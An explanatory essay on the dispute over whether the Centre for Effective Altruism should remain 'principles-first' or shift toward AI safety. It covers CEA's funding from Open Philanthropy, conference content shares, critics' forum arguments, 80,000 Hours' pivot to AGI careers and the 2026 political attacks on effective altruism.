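# Should effective altruism stay principles-first or refocus on AI safety? The debate over the Centre for Effective Altruism's direction

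## What did the Centre for Effective Altruism commit to in 2024?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then to do it with their limited time and money. Some give part of their income to charities that researchers rate highly. Others choose a career for the good they expect it to do. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, which Jamil (2026) posted on the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, Singer estimates that the movement includes tens of thousands of people worldwide.

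EA members use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that people work on. The largest are global health and development, the welfare of farmed animals, and the reduction of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. AI safety, which falls mostly under existential risk, is technical and policy work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Much of this work prepares for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. Estimates of when AGI will arrive are called "timelines". They matter here because two people with the same values can disagree about what a conference organiser should do next spring if one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty.

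The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) builds the community from which people go on to distribute bed nets or do AI research, but it does neither itself. It runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, the website where most of this debate took place, and supports hundreds of local and university groups. It also has a communications team and a community health team, which deals with interpersonal problems, and it now makes grants through EA Funds. Nearly all of CEA's effect on the world therefore depends on who hears about EA, what they hear first and whom they meet, so a change in its emphasis could change what many other people work on.

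### What cause neutrality requires

Both sides of the dispute appeal to cause neutrality, which the EA Forum's *Cause neutrality* entry defines as the view that people should rank causes by impartial estimates of impact, not by how visible a cause is or how attached they are to it. In the entry's example, someone who values everyone's welfare equally, and who thinks other work would help people more, should not fund dementia research just because a relative had dementia.

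That definition doesn't require equal shares. *Stefan Schubert: Understanding cause-neutrality* (EA Global, 2017) distinguishes choosing causes impartially from investing in several causes, and points out that the first is compatible with a movement that works on a single cause. Suppose a funder has $10 million and judges that money does twice as much good in AI safety as in farmed animal welfare. If AI safety has good projects for the whole sum, the neutral choice is to give it everything. If the good projects run out at $6 million, the neutral choice may be to give the other $4 million to animal welfare. The split alone therefore doesn't show whether the funder was neutral. An organisation that spreads its effort evenly may be avoiding a hard comparison, while one that concentrates on AI may have compared the causes honestly or may have settled on AI beforehand.

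There are good reasons to support several causes, such as uncertainty about which is best and diminishing returns within each. But anyone who relies on these additional reasons has to argue for them.

### The Infrastructure Fund's plan of December 2023

The phrase "principles-first" was in use before CEA's new head adopted it. The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for groups, podcasts, research and other work to strengthen the EA community. In December 2023 Caleb Parikh, who led the fund's parent, EA Funds, and Linch Zhang proposed narrowing what it paid for in *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*. The fund had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020, and Parikh thought its purpose had never been clear. Besides local EA groups, it had backed AI safety retreats, fundraising for global health charities and meetups for the neighbouring rationality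 community. Its managers kept having to decide, for instance, how to weigh a career spent on present-day problems against one spent on the long-term future. Donors could not easily judge the results either, which mattered more as the fund moved away from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA organisations, towards small individual donors.

Under the new plan, the fund would support people trying to find the actions that do the most good, counting everyone's welfare impartially and giving weight to how many are affected. Parikh and Zhang explained that it would do this without presupposing "specific empirical beliefs about the world (like AGI timelines or shrimp sentience)". In their examples, the fund would support university EA groups and research comparing one cause with another. It would not support projects focused on any single cause, including AI safety, which ruled out an introductory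 website on AI safety, travel grants for a conference on alternative proteins and a student society for global health. A group for professionals in an American technology hub was a borderline case, and a different fund should pay for it if it turned out to be mostly about AI safety.

Parikh's reasons were partly historical. He thought EA had brought thoughtful, selfless people together and noticed important problems early, but had then drifted towards recruitment and no longer did much to identify them. The November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, had hurt the movement's reputation, though less than many supposed. He also described a coordination problem in which the organisations most central to EA might each decide to work directly on a cause, even if collectively they would want more resources to go to the shared community.

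A commenter noted that under the plan, small outreach projects in global health would have nowhere obvious to apply, because the sister fund for that cause was not taking applications. Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem. Parikh and Zhang also said it was an open question whether the vision was philosophically coherent and whether one narrow worldview would end up dominating the fund. Tom Barnes, a fund manager, later cautioned against reading the plan as a verdict on the whole movement. He explained the focus as a matter of comparative advantage, since larger funders were putting more into cause-specific work and the overall share going to principles-first work was therefore probably falling. Another manager, Harri, reported in a later update that the fund was happy with its focus and expected it to have much in common with CEA's, but was not bound to CEA's version.

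### Robinson's post

When CEA was looking for a new leader in 2023, Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson wrote in *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director* that they would welcome candidates who wanted to change the organisation significantly. They chose Zachary Robinson, who had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. CEA announced his appointment in *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023), and he started in February 2024, according to its *Zachary Robinson* page. Robinson and his chief of staff later said that becoming an AI organisation was one of the options CEA had turned down.

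On 20 August 2024 Zach Robinson set out the decision on the EA Forum. CEA would promote the principles of EA ahead of any cause or set of causes. He named four:

- Scope sensitivity: numbers matter, so saving a thousand lives is far more important than saving ten.
- Scout mindset: people should try to find out what is true, and should not set out to defend what they already believe.
- Impartiality: help should go to those who need it most, however distant or unlike the helper they are. In practice this often means people in poor countries, animals and future generations.
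- Recognition of tradeoffs: time and money are limited, so doing good requires choosing.

The list was not new, and Robinson presented the policy as a continuation of CEA's existing approach. He added that long-serving staff gave different answers when he asked what "principles-first" had meant at CEA.

Robinson's first argument is about recruitment. He worries that outreach for single causes would never reach people who ask how to do more good with a career or a donation before they care about any particular problem. He gives himself as an example. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he liked the idea of a career spent helping others as much as possible, and worked on global health and farmed animals. He still thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged technology workers in the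 San Francisco Bay Area. Many hours of conversation with colleagues changed his mind, and it mattered to him that they shared his values and were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor.

The story shows how the mechanism can work but not how common it is, and Robinson grants that other people are put off by abstract principles and come in through a cause they find exciting. His argument needs an estimate of how many capable people would come to important work, including AI safety, through a principles-first community but not through direct outreach for those causes. He gives no such figure. One commenter on the post estimated that potentially 75% of newcomers to AI safety in Australia and New Zealand had not come through EA. If that rough guess about one region is close to right, AI safety there no longer depends on EA for most of its recruits, though EA may still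 supply some whom nobody else would have reached.

The second argument is that a community committed to a method can change course when the facts change. Robinson credits EA's habits of mind with its early attention to farmed animals, pandemics and AI. He thinks a community devoted purely to making AI safe would be worse at handling what might come next, such as how to govern a world that has AGI or whether digital minds can have experiences that matter. Even someone convinced that AI is the defining problem of the century could accept this argument, since those later problems also come from AI. But it assumes there will be time to notice such problems and reassign people to them.

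Third, Robinson argues that people from different causes learn from one another. For example, AI safety advocates took advice from experienced animal welfare campaigners on regulation and on pressing AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. He also cites a 2019 survey of the EA community in which 42% of respondents had come to prioritise a different cause since joining, and infers that at least thousands of people have switched. The figure suggests that people in EA change their minds, but it is weaker evidence that arguments between people from different causes changed them, because people would also move towards a cause that the community's events and jobs favoured. In reply to a commenter, Robinson himself worried that when organisations make it easier for people with certain priorities to take part, those choices partly shape the community's priorities.

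### What Robinson concedes

Robinson then gives four reasons for thinking that more resources should go to specific causes, or that EA should split up. The community may have faults that it cannot or will not fix, and he thinks complaints about diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest have merit. Because a large, connected community shares risks, a scandal in AI safety can damage animal activists who had nothing to do with it. EA principles can lead some people to focus dangerously on maximising or to work themselves sick. Finally, some causes may be much more important than others, in which case specialising would build expertise and useful relationships.

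His reply, that EA should be improved rather than abandoned and that no flawless alternative community exists, answers the first of these and partly answers the next two. It does little to answer the fourth, because even a well-run EA would face the question of whether one cause is so important that most of its effort should go there. On that question, Robinson is not confident that either approach is much better than the other. He says CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has since turned to AGI, can take different approaches to community building, and he thinks it extremely likely that promoting EA principles should be one of them. "Both should exist, and I'm focusing on the latter," he writes.

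So Robinson's claim is about the division of labour, and he gives two reasons why CEA should be the one to promote EA principles. Doing so has long been its mission, and it already has the staff and programmes. He says he will not argue the point in depth. He also does not say how the movement should divide its money and talent, so a critic could accept that somebody should promote EA principles and still think that too much of both goes to it.

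Robinson also did not promise that CEA would treat all causes alike. He wanted its work to be principles-first but not principles-only, because EA is supposed to lead to action and action requires choosing problems. When CEA had made such choices, it had given AI safety more attention than any other cause. Robinson expected that to continue, though the balance might change, and he sometimes worried that the emphasis could go too far. He is personally inclined to put AI well ahead of other existential risks. He also rejected the idea that CEA should adopt the community's average view of which causes matter, because some members have thought about the question more than others and because CEA exists to benefit the world rather than to satisfy the community.

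### Are the principles too vague?

A commenter writing as Arepo, the first to object at length, thought the four principles were closer to "applause lights", phrases that win approval without committing anyone to anything, than to statements of intent. Arepo asked what CEA would do differently because it recognised tradeoffs. Scope sensitivity seemed to Arepo to be part of impartiality, and any serious attempt to do good seemed to require careful thinking already. Arepo also argued that if CEA had professed the same principles for years, restating them gave no reason to expect it to do better where it had fallen short.

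Robinson answered that the principles have content and that the rest of the world badly underuses them. A project can be impartial without being sensitive to scale, or the reverse. He thought the Gates Foundation's education programme in the United States was sensitive to scale but not impartial, since an impartial funder would also have considered schools in Nigeria. He thought animal shelters were impartial across species but insensitive to scale, because campaigns aimed at companies help far more animals per dollar. He wrote that the principles were there to guide action and did not have to be surprising. Arepo disputed the shelter example, arguing that a shelter that favours pets is hardly impartial.

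Robinson is more convincing on whether the principles overlap, since the education example works even if the shelter one does not. But Arepo's main complaint still stands. The principles rule out some things, such as a CEA that cares only about its members' home towns, but they do not determine whether AI safety should get a third of CEA's attention or nearly all of it, because people who hold all four principles disagree about that. The post's plain statements about programmes are more predictive: moderators do not accept or reject Forum posts by cause, and admission to conferences depends partly on how well applicants understand and apply the principles, whatever cause they work on. An outsider could tell if CEA broke either commitment. Arepo wanted more statements like these, including an account of how CEA actually weighs the long-term future against animal welfare.

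## Do CEA's funding and programmes fit its principles-first promise?

The people who use CEA's conferences, groups and website mostly do not pay for them. Robinson (2024) acknowledged in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* that most of CEA's money that year came from a single team at Open Philanthropy, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The team dealt mainly with risks from emerging technologies. CEA therefore relied largely on money meant for a particular group of causes, even though it had promised to put EA's principles ahead of any cause.

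Robinson described two constraints that came with this money. The first was donor intent: he thought it would probably be wrong to spend the team's grants on a conference purely about animal welfare. The second was that CEA had to show progress on the measures its funder cared about if it wanted further grants. The second constraint probably matters more, because it can affect every programme and not just an occasional event. For example, if a funder counts the people who move into work on catastrophic risks, a group organiser who helps a student find a job in farmed animal welfare does not add to that count, even though the organiser may have done a great deal of good.

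Robinson said he was interested in running more events on animals and global health. He expected obstacles, because funders differ in how much they will pay for community building and some staff might not be interested. He also wanted to diversify CEA's funding "to better reflect a principles-first approach", which suggests he thought the existing funding did not reflect it well.

It is hard to quantify how much CEA depended, or still depends, on its donors. Robinson gave no amount or percentage, and Arepo, the commenter who had found the principles vague, wanted CEA to publish a breakdown. In the same discussion, Robinson wrote that donors' influence had, if anything, weakened after recent changes at CEA and Open Philanthropy, but that he was very unsure how things would settle.

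Zach Robinson and his chief of staff, Oscar, put CEA's operating costs for 2025 at $21.8 million, 7% more than in 2024. Excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office, both of which CEA took over during the year, costs rose 0.4% to $20.5 million. Their report does not identify who funded this spending.

### Are the influences on CEA independent?

Robinson listed three influences on how CEA weighs causes: its funders, its staff's opinions, and its deference to experts and to people in senior roles at EA organisations. In an informal 2023 survey, staff most often chose reducing existential risk as a priority, followed by existential security from AI. Robinson did not think it essential to settle how much the experts should count, because all three influences favoured existential risk.

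A commenter called Jason gave a reason to find that agreement less reassuring. He argued that what CEA can get funded affects who wants to work there, and the staff then help decide which experts to listen to. If so, the agreement partly reflects the funder's own view. Jason added that existential risk had not become more important when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, started funding work on it, or less important when his fraud came out.

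Robinson saw a similar problem with the experts. CEA could use surveys from the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of invited EA leaders, to justify more emphasis on existential risk. If the organisers then invited more people from that field, the next survey would favour it even more. Another commenter, David Moss, asked whether the wider community's views should also count, with extra weight for members who had thought hard about causes. Robinson agreed that those views should be one input among many. Moss expected CEA's staff, donors and chosen experts to hold a narrower range of views than even the most engaged members.

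Jason proposed fairly modest remedies. CEA could tell newcomers early on when they are hearing so much about one cause for practical reasons, such as funding. It could also publish rules to protect its shared programmes, and funders could stop judging community builders by which causes their recruits choose. A funder could still build a community around existential risk, but should call it that and not "general EA".

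### What CEA puts in front of people

At the EA Global conferences of 2023, 33% of the content on the three main stages was about cross-cause topics such as skills, comparing causes and growing the movement. Of the cause-specific content, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development and 15% about animal welfare. Existential risk therefore made up about 43% of all content on those stages, global health and development about 14% and animal welfare about 10%.

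Existential risk therefore got about three times as much of the programme as global health, and more than all the cross-cause sessions together. That seems inconsistent with Robinson's statement that CEA's programmes all promote EA's principles more than any specific answer. In CEA's defence, the figures leave out workshops and meetups, where cross-cause material was more common, and a talk on one cause can still teach people how to compare causes. Existential risk also includes pandemics and other dangers, so AI safety's share was probably below 43%.

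The clearest case of money affecting a programme came in 2024, when CEA devoted its EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area to global catastrophic risks. Its reasons included its funder's priorities, the kind of people who usually attended there, and a wish to experiment with conferences on particular causes. Robinson called the event a notable exception to CEA's practice of admitting people from a range of causes. OllieBase, replying to a commenter on CEA's behalf, said it had no plans for another but might still run other events on single causes. The 2025 Bay Area conference had no such theme and was the biggest EA Global in the United States since 2022.

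CEA's introductory course is more evenly divided, at least by number of weeks. The first three weeks use global health to show how much more good some actions do than others, and readings on animals to extend people's concern beyond humans. The next three cover longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future should be a priority), the argument that this may be the most important century in history, and risks from AI. The last weeks cover less common causes, thinking for oneself and putting the ideas into practice. A newcomer could still come away thinking that global health and animals are examples used to teach a method that leads to working on AI. Many people in EA may have come to their views that way, but it is also a reason to want the opposing arguments in the syllabus.

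Even some people who work on AI felt that the emphasis had become too narrow. Holly Elmore of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, welcomed Robinson's post because she had grown alienated from a community that seemed to care only about technical AI safety. She complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund PauseAI and that EA favoured desk work over public campaigning. Funders can evidently narrow the kinds of work done within a cause, as well as the range of causes supported.

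### Is the community CEA's team or its customer?

If CEA's emphasis partly follows its funder, it matters who else influences it. Robinson had rejected the idea that CEA should mirror the community's average view and wrote, "I view the community as CEA's team, not its customers."

Arepo thought this sounded like a way of never having to answer criticism. CEA's main programmes all look like services to the community. Arepo argued that donors should judge CEA by how well it equips people in EA to do good, just as they judge the charity GiveDirectly by how well it serves the poor people who receive its cash. Another commenter, AGB, agreed and compared the community to the parishioners of a church. AGB wrote that CEA should change its name if it could not or would not serve its members.

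AGB explained the point about the name by quoting an analogy Jason had made earlier. In it, a Center for Medical Studies gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The centre hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes one of its flagship conferences to it. Jason did not object to any of this, but thought such a centre should not appear to speak for doctors in general or use a name that suggests a balanced view of medicine.

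The analogy is a good argument that CEA should be candid, and Robinson's openness about its funding partly does this. It describes CEA less well, because CEA also runs a forum where people can argue for any cause. EA also exists partly to find out which causes matter most, whereas a medical centre has no duty to find the most important organ, so CEA's tilt could come from an honest comparison of causes as well as from its funding.

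Ben West, who had left CEA by then, replied that it is the Centre for Effective Altruism, not the Centre for Effective Altruists, and that it exists to advance an idea. Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs the discussion site LessWrong, did not think this settled the matter. Habryka argued that CEA has much of its power because people see it as representing the community and have let it solve coordination problems for them, on the condition that it acts on their behalf. Habryka had helped found EA Global and had run it for about two years. When CEA took over an earlier summit from another organisation, both sides had thought it important to have one central annual conference.

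Jason took a middle position, arguing that CEA's obligations vary by programme. Anybody can start a rival conference, so CEA may largely choose its own speakers, as long as it does not obstruct people who want to hold other events in the same city that week. But a university can usually sustain only one EA group, and the movement gains little from having several forums. When CEA fills one of these roles, it owes more to the people who might otherwise have filled it. This distinction is more useful than the argument over labels because it shows where a tilt towards AI would do most harm, which is in programmes without competitors, such as a campus's only EA group, where students who dislike the emphasis have no alternative.

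CEA's staff defended the word "team". Sarah Cheng, who worked on the EA Forum, said user feedback was vital to the site but pleasing users was not the final aim. Regular users mostly disliked CEA's 2023 redesign of the Forum, but the new users Cheng interviewed overwhelmingly liked it, and she thought the redesign had been right.

Robinson suggested putting the customer metaphor aside. If CEA had customers, he argued, they were its donors. He wrote that CEA ultimately wants to help children at risk of malaria, caged chickens and those whom an existential catastrophe would kill or prevent from existing. CEA judges its conferences mainly by how many people change careers for the better, and it had cut back on meals and snacks to save money.

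Jason objected that this made the critics sound self-interested. The disagreement was over whose judgement should count when donors, staff and community members, all trying to help the world, differ on how to do it. Robinson ranked donors as the nearest thing to customers, which gives the critics more reason to worry about whose judgement counts. Habryka replied that the community contributes far more than the donors do, through the work of people who direct their lives by EA's ideas.

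### Growth becomes the priority

In March 2025 Zach and Oscar published a two-year strategy. CEA would practise "stewardship", taking more responsibility for the whole movement by setting common goals, looking after EA's reputation and helping organisations coordinate. It had decided against becoming an AI organisation, winding down, breaking up or changing its name. Its position in the dispute over customers had not changed, though it expected that helping the community would nearly always be its best way of doing good.

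The strategy's main aim was growth, which CEA had deliberately put aside in 2024 while it hired more than 20 people and cut its spending by about a quarter. CEA now wanted more people in EA, a better public image, and a wider range of donors for both the movement and itself. The strategy described such heavy dependence on Open Philanthropy as a huge risk to EA organisations, and acknowledged that CEA was among those that had never learned to raise money elsewhere.

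The merger with EA Funds, which took effect on 1 July 2025, gave CEA an animal welfare fund that raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. This probably did more to broaden CEA's work across causes than any likely change to a conference timetable would. But the money goes to the fund's grantees, not to CEA's own budget, so it does little to reduce CEA's dependence on its main funder. The Infrastructure Fund, which had adopted its own principles-first plan in 2023, was maintaining only minimal operations until CEA could hire a full-time leader. The global health fund was in the same position, and CEA said only that it would "possibly" hire a full-time chair for it.

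CEA beat its growth targets for 2025. It counts people at several levels of involvement, from those who read a few pages of its website to those who take jobs with a large impact. It had aimed to increase the number at each level by 7.5–10%, and each grew by 20–25% after two years of moderate decline. The broadest level rose from about 47,000 people to 58,000, and the narrowest from about 2,250 to 2,700, although the last figure is partly an estimate because CEA lost a source of data in November. CEA's target for 2026 was 10–15%, and it aimed for faster growth from 2027.

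Since spending hardly rose on a like-for-like basis, this is good evidence that CEA became better at attracting people, but not of what those people learned. The totals do not separate people who came for malaria charities from those who came for AI safety, and attendance could have risen just as much whether newcomers learned to compare causes or adopted the one they heard about most.

### Does growth crowd out the principles?

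A former CEA employee argued this point on the EA Forum in May 2026. The critic supported principles-first stewardship but thought CEA was doing something else. Zach and Oscar had called growth "Community Building 101", but the critic thought it was a maxim for startups. In the critic's view, EA tries to move people along a "funnel" towards careers and donations that community builders already consider valuable. If the organisers know in advance where people should end up, how to do the most good is no longer really an open question.

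The best evidence for this came from the critic's own experience managing CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021. The critic had judged the groups mainly by whether members went on to jobs that looked impactful. Group organisers often gave members career advice, so their funding could depend on what their advisees decided. The critic now regarded judging groups this way as a mistake, but did not claim to know how much it had distorted the advice. Jason had warned about the same incentive in 2024.

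The critic also objected to CEA's work on EA's image. The critic argued that FTX was a failure of trust within a movement whose leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried, and that better publicity could not repair it. CEA wanted its messages to be both honest and positive, but some truths about EA are not positive. If the real reason for growth was to find recruits for AI safety, the critic thought it would be more honest to recruit for that directly.

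The critic's further claim that EA is "dying" as a community is less well supported. It relies largely on the critic's acquaintances, few of whom still took part in EA's groups or Forum, and on a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology. The poll predates CEA's 2025 strategy, so it cannot show that strategy's effects. CEA had also foreseen part of the objection. In its strategy, it warned against chasing numbers for their own sake and against growth that damaged the community's habits of thought, and in 2025 it held back programmes that it judged unready to expand. Those precautions are sensible, but CEA could take them all and still not know whether its recruits reason well about causes. One commenter shared the critic's distrust of paid community builders, but thought that growing the movement made sense and that somebody had to measure it. William MacAskill,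 one of EA's founders, had also argued for cultivating the community ahead of growing it.

### The attacks of 2026

CEA soon had less control over how the public heard about EA. In September 2026, after leading figures in AI called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking EA by name. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said organisations linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) saw the attacks as a way to discredit wider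 anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

The episode supports Robinson's 2024 concession about shared risk. Charities that had nothing to do with AI policy now belonged to a movement that the government was denouncing over AI. The White House also used EA's animal work to discredit people worried about AI, accusing EA in a memo of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

Robinson gave CEA's answer to the news agency AFP in November, as reported in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He saw the attention as a chance to explain EA to curious people, and said the movement was on the rise again after several difficult years. He said that AI safety currently got the most emphasis, but that it would be false to equate EA with it. He added that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI.

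Robinson had an obvious reason to stress EA's breadth while the government was calling it a doomsday movement, but he had said much the same about AI safety in 2024, when nobody was attacking EA on those grounds. His claim that global health received more money than AI in each of the past several years is plausible. In the post on Peter Singer's newsletter, Jamil says donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities recommended by evaluators such as GiveWell, which concentrates on global health. That shows how large the global health side is, but it is a cumulative total, and the post gives no equivalent for AI. The $30 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI in 2017, which Scribner mentions, is a single grant. Neither figure is enough to confirm Robinson's claim about yearly funding.

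Even if Robinson is right, the comparison covers how the movement's donors spend their money, while CEA mostly influences people's careers. Global health charities can spend very large donations on bed nets and medicine, whereas the funder that provided most of CEA's budget was paying to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks. Most donations could therefore go to global health even if CEA's conferences and courses steered most of their recruits towards AI.

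## Do short AI timelines mean that EA organisations should turn to AI?

Some people in EA think its organisations ought to steer recruits towards AI, and should do it faster and more openly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within years.
2. It could cause a catastrophe, and too few people are working to prevent one.
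3. Work on other causes, and general recruitment to EA, will pay off too late or matter less than work on AI.
4. EA organisations should therefore move their effort to AI now.

Many people in EA accept the first two claims but reject the conclusion, because they doubt the claim about other causes and general recruitment. That claim also conflates two ideas. AI might reduce the good a malaria programme does, for instance by curing malaria before the programme has achieved much. Or the programme might do as much good as ever while AI safety did more.

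### Recruiting people without EA

An early version of the argument was about recruitment. Claire Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, proposed that people in EA who put existential risk first should recruit by talking about the risk and say less about EA and longtermism. Zabel led Open Philanthropy's team for longtermist community growth but was giving her own view, in a piece she had written in July 2022 as a memo for a retreat. Many of her colleagues had first accepted EA's principles, then come to care about the far future, and then started to worry about AI. She thought newcomers could skip most of these steps, because someone who believes that a few reckless people may soon destroy everything they love already has a reason to help.

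Zabel asked what people in EA would do if they woke up with no memory of the movement and then heard that existential risks might be imminent. She doubted they would recruit help by first teaching people a demanding moral philosophy. She was also uneasy about introducing people to EA while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem.

She gave the best evidence against her own proposal. She said that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA, and that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or pandemics who had been drawn in by the risk alone, though this was less true by 2023. In the comments, OllieBase objected that EA's priorities could change again. OllieBase argued that if the movement had stopped explaining its principles in the early 2010s and just told people to earn money to give to effective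 charities, it might have taken much longer to notice AI.

Zabel accepted that the welfare of digital minds might turn out to matter more than keeping AI under control, which would make recruits who cared only about existential risk less useful. She therefore proposed a medium-sized shift for a few years and wanted to keep recruitment through EA strong. Her position is close to Robinson's later view that both approaches should exist, and it gives CEA no particular reason to be the organisation that shifts.

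### 80,000 Hours changes course

80,000 Hours (2025) went further. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI, a decision it called a bet. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its timelines had shortened. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place, and that it could help more people do so.

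Some of 80,000 Hours' programmes barely changed, because they already favoured AI. Its headhunters had long concentrated on AI, and its advisers would see mostly the same kinds of people, though they would set a higher bar for those not mainly interested in AI. The public material changed more. According to Niel Bowerman, its chief executive, about 80% of podcast episodes would be about AI, up from around 40% over the previous two years. It would stop writing articles unrelated to AGI and do little or no research on other careers. The job board would still list posts in global health, climate and animal welfare, but staff would spend less time looking for them.

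80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online, and its general career guide would still come out as a book. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify if it helped the transition to AGI go better. The organisation did not think everyone who wanted to do good should work on AI, and it said its values had not changed.

Oscar Howie, CEA's chief of staff, agreed about the values and replied that 80,000 Hours was putting EA principles into practice by responding to new information, even if CEA might draw different conclusions. CEA still thought it could contribute most by helping EA grow, and it expected to fill some of the gaps that 80,000 Hours would leave. The two organisations could share principles and value AI safety highly but still choose differently, because each also had to judge what it was good at.

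### The lost entry point

Rockwell, a commenter, was excited by 80,000 Hours' new direction but wanted it to have a new name. The organisation had spent thirteen years building an audience and a reputation for advice across causes, and Rockwell did not think smaller organisations could replace it soon. Zach Groff, who worked on AI full-time, was disappointed. He pointed out that existential risk is not the top cause of most people in EA, and that about 30% of them say they would not have got involved if EA had not focused on their top cause.

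University groups felt the problem quickly. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, had encouraged students who finished an introductory course to apply to 80,000 Hours for career advice. He expected to stop, because he could no longer present it as a source of advice on every kind of EA career. Another commenter, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, had discovered EA through 80,000 Hours and later came to see existential risk as a top priority. This commenter would probably have skipped a website about AI, and might have taken years longer to find EA and then AI safety. Like Robinson's story, this is a single case, but it shows how AI safety could end up with fewer supporters if an organisation narrows its appeal to AI.

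80,000 Hours accepted much of this. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined from CEA, expected fewer people to enter EA but thought the change was worth it. Arden Koehler, who led the web programme, conceded that the audience might shrink, though she hoped to reach older people and others motivated by urgency. Cody Fenwick said that staff had considered a separate website for AI, but that the existing one did not reflect how urgent they thought the problem was. Neel Nanda thought the change was more honest, because if the advisers had strong views about where people should end up, it was better to say so than to seem open to everything.

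Another commenter argued that 80,000 Hours should be neutral between causes because EA should have at least one organisation that gives career advice across causes, and 80,000 Hours is the best placed to do it. In the discussion of the announcement, someone replied that, by the same reasoning, 80,000 Hours should focus on AI, because EA urgently needs good career advice on AI and 80,000 Hours is the best placed to give it. Both arguments are valid, but the same staff can't act on both. As the second commenter recognised, the choice depends on which need matters more over the next few years and which one another organisation could meet sooner.

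One argument for 80,000 Hours' shift to AI is that Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good already offered advice on other causes. One commenter applied Jason's test of CEA to 80,000 Hours and concluded that careers advice is not a natural monopoly, unlike a university group or the EA Forum. This defence of 80,000 Hours therefore does not apply to several of CEA's programmes.

### Who decides, and what would change their minds?

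The way 80,000 Hours announced the decision also caused resentment. In *80000 Hours Pivots to AI and How EA Should Handle Community*, a self-described young newcomer accepted that the shift might be justified but complained that the community had had too little say and information. Nick Laing thought the announcement ignored the shift's most serious costs, including the effect on people who worked on other causes. Bowerman apologised for the hurt, and Koehler wished she had done more to show that 80,000 Hours had thought about the tradeoffs. Messinger said the organisation had been talking about the change for more than a year. But Bowerman told Laing that 80,000 Hours' purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. On that view, it had to explain the decision to the community but didn't have to give it a vote, which is close to what Robinson had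 said about CEA.

Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI stalled at an impressive but not transformative level. Koehler admitted that its reputation might suffer, but thought it should still tell people what it believed and how unsure it was. Siebe Rozendal asked why people worried only about the organisation being wrong, when it would gain credibility if it had identified the most important cause early. Rozendal's point is fair, but being right about AI would not bring back a neutral careers service if the movement later needed one.

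Untanglerfish wanted 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to a condition for returning to a broader focus, such as investment in AI falling below a stated amount or models failing a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had named no figure or date. It had said only that it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong and that its threshold for changing the overall approach was reasonably high.

80,000 Hours' later change of forecast shows why a stated condition would have helped. Until January 2026 its website described AGI by 2030 as plausible. The current version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says "within the next decade", and a footnote explains that staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The strategy stayed the same. That may be reasonable, since AGI in 2033 would still be soon, but outsiders had no way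 of knowing how much later the expected date would have to be before the strategy changed.

A critic whom Koehler quotes went further and wrote that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done" about which cause matters most. Koehler answered that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. She is right that an organisation can't constantly reopen every question. Still, if 80,000 Hours does almost no research outside AI, it is unlikely to discover that another cause has become more important. It will need other people to do that, and some of them will probably come from the general EA community.

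### Does AI make other work useless?

In July 2025 a team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined the claim that AI makes work on other causes almost worthless. They had often heard this claim at the Bay Area EA Global, including from people who had begun to doubt their own projects.

Some people argue that EA organisations should turn to AI because a well-behaved superintelligence will solve the other problems anyway. The team replied that solving many problems takes more than intelligence. AI might invent cheap cultured meat, for example, but companies would still have to build the factories, and people would have to be willing to eat it. Meat producers would also use AI, perhaps to make factory farms more profitable. An AI that follows the preferences most people have today might not try to close those farms. Even if AI ended factory farming in five years, campaigns could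 prevent a great deal of suffering before then.

Others argue that if AI kills everyone, nothing else will have mattered. But if the chance of this is 10%, work on health or animals keeps its value in the other 90% of cases. Another argument is that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so people should save their resources and wait. The team answered that some knowledge will last, such as which animals can suffer, and that a field that stops work loses its experts. They also noted that if AI makes the future too unpredictable for animal campaigners to plan, it should make planning harder for people in AI safety too.

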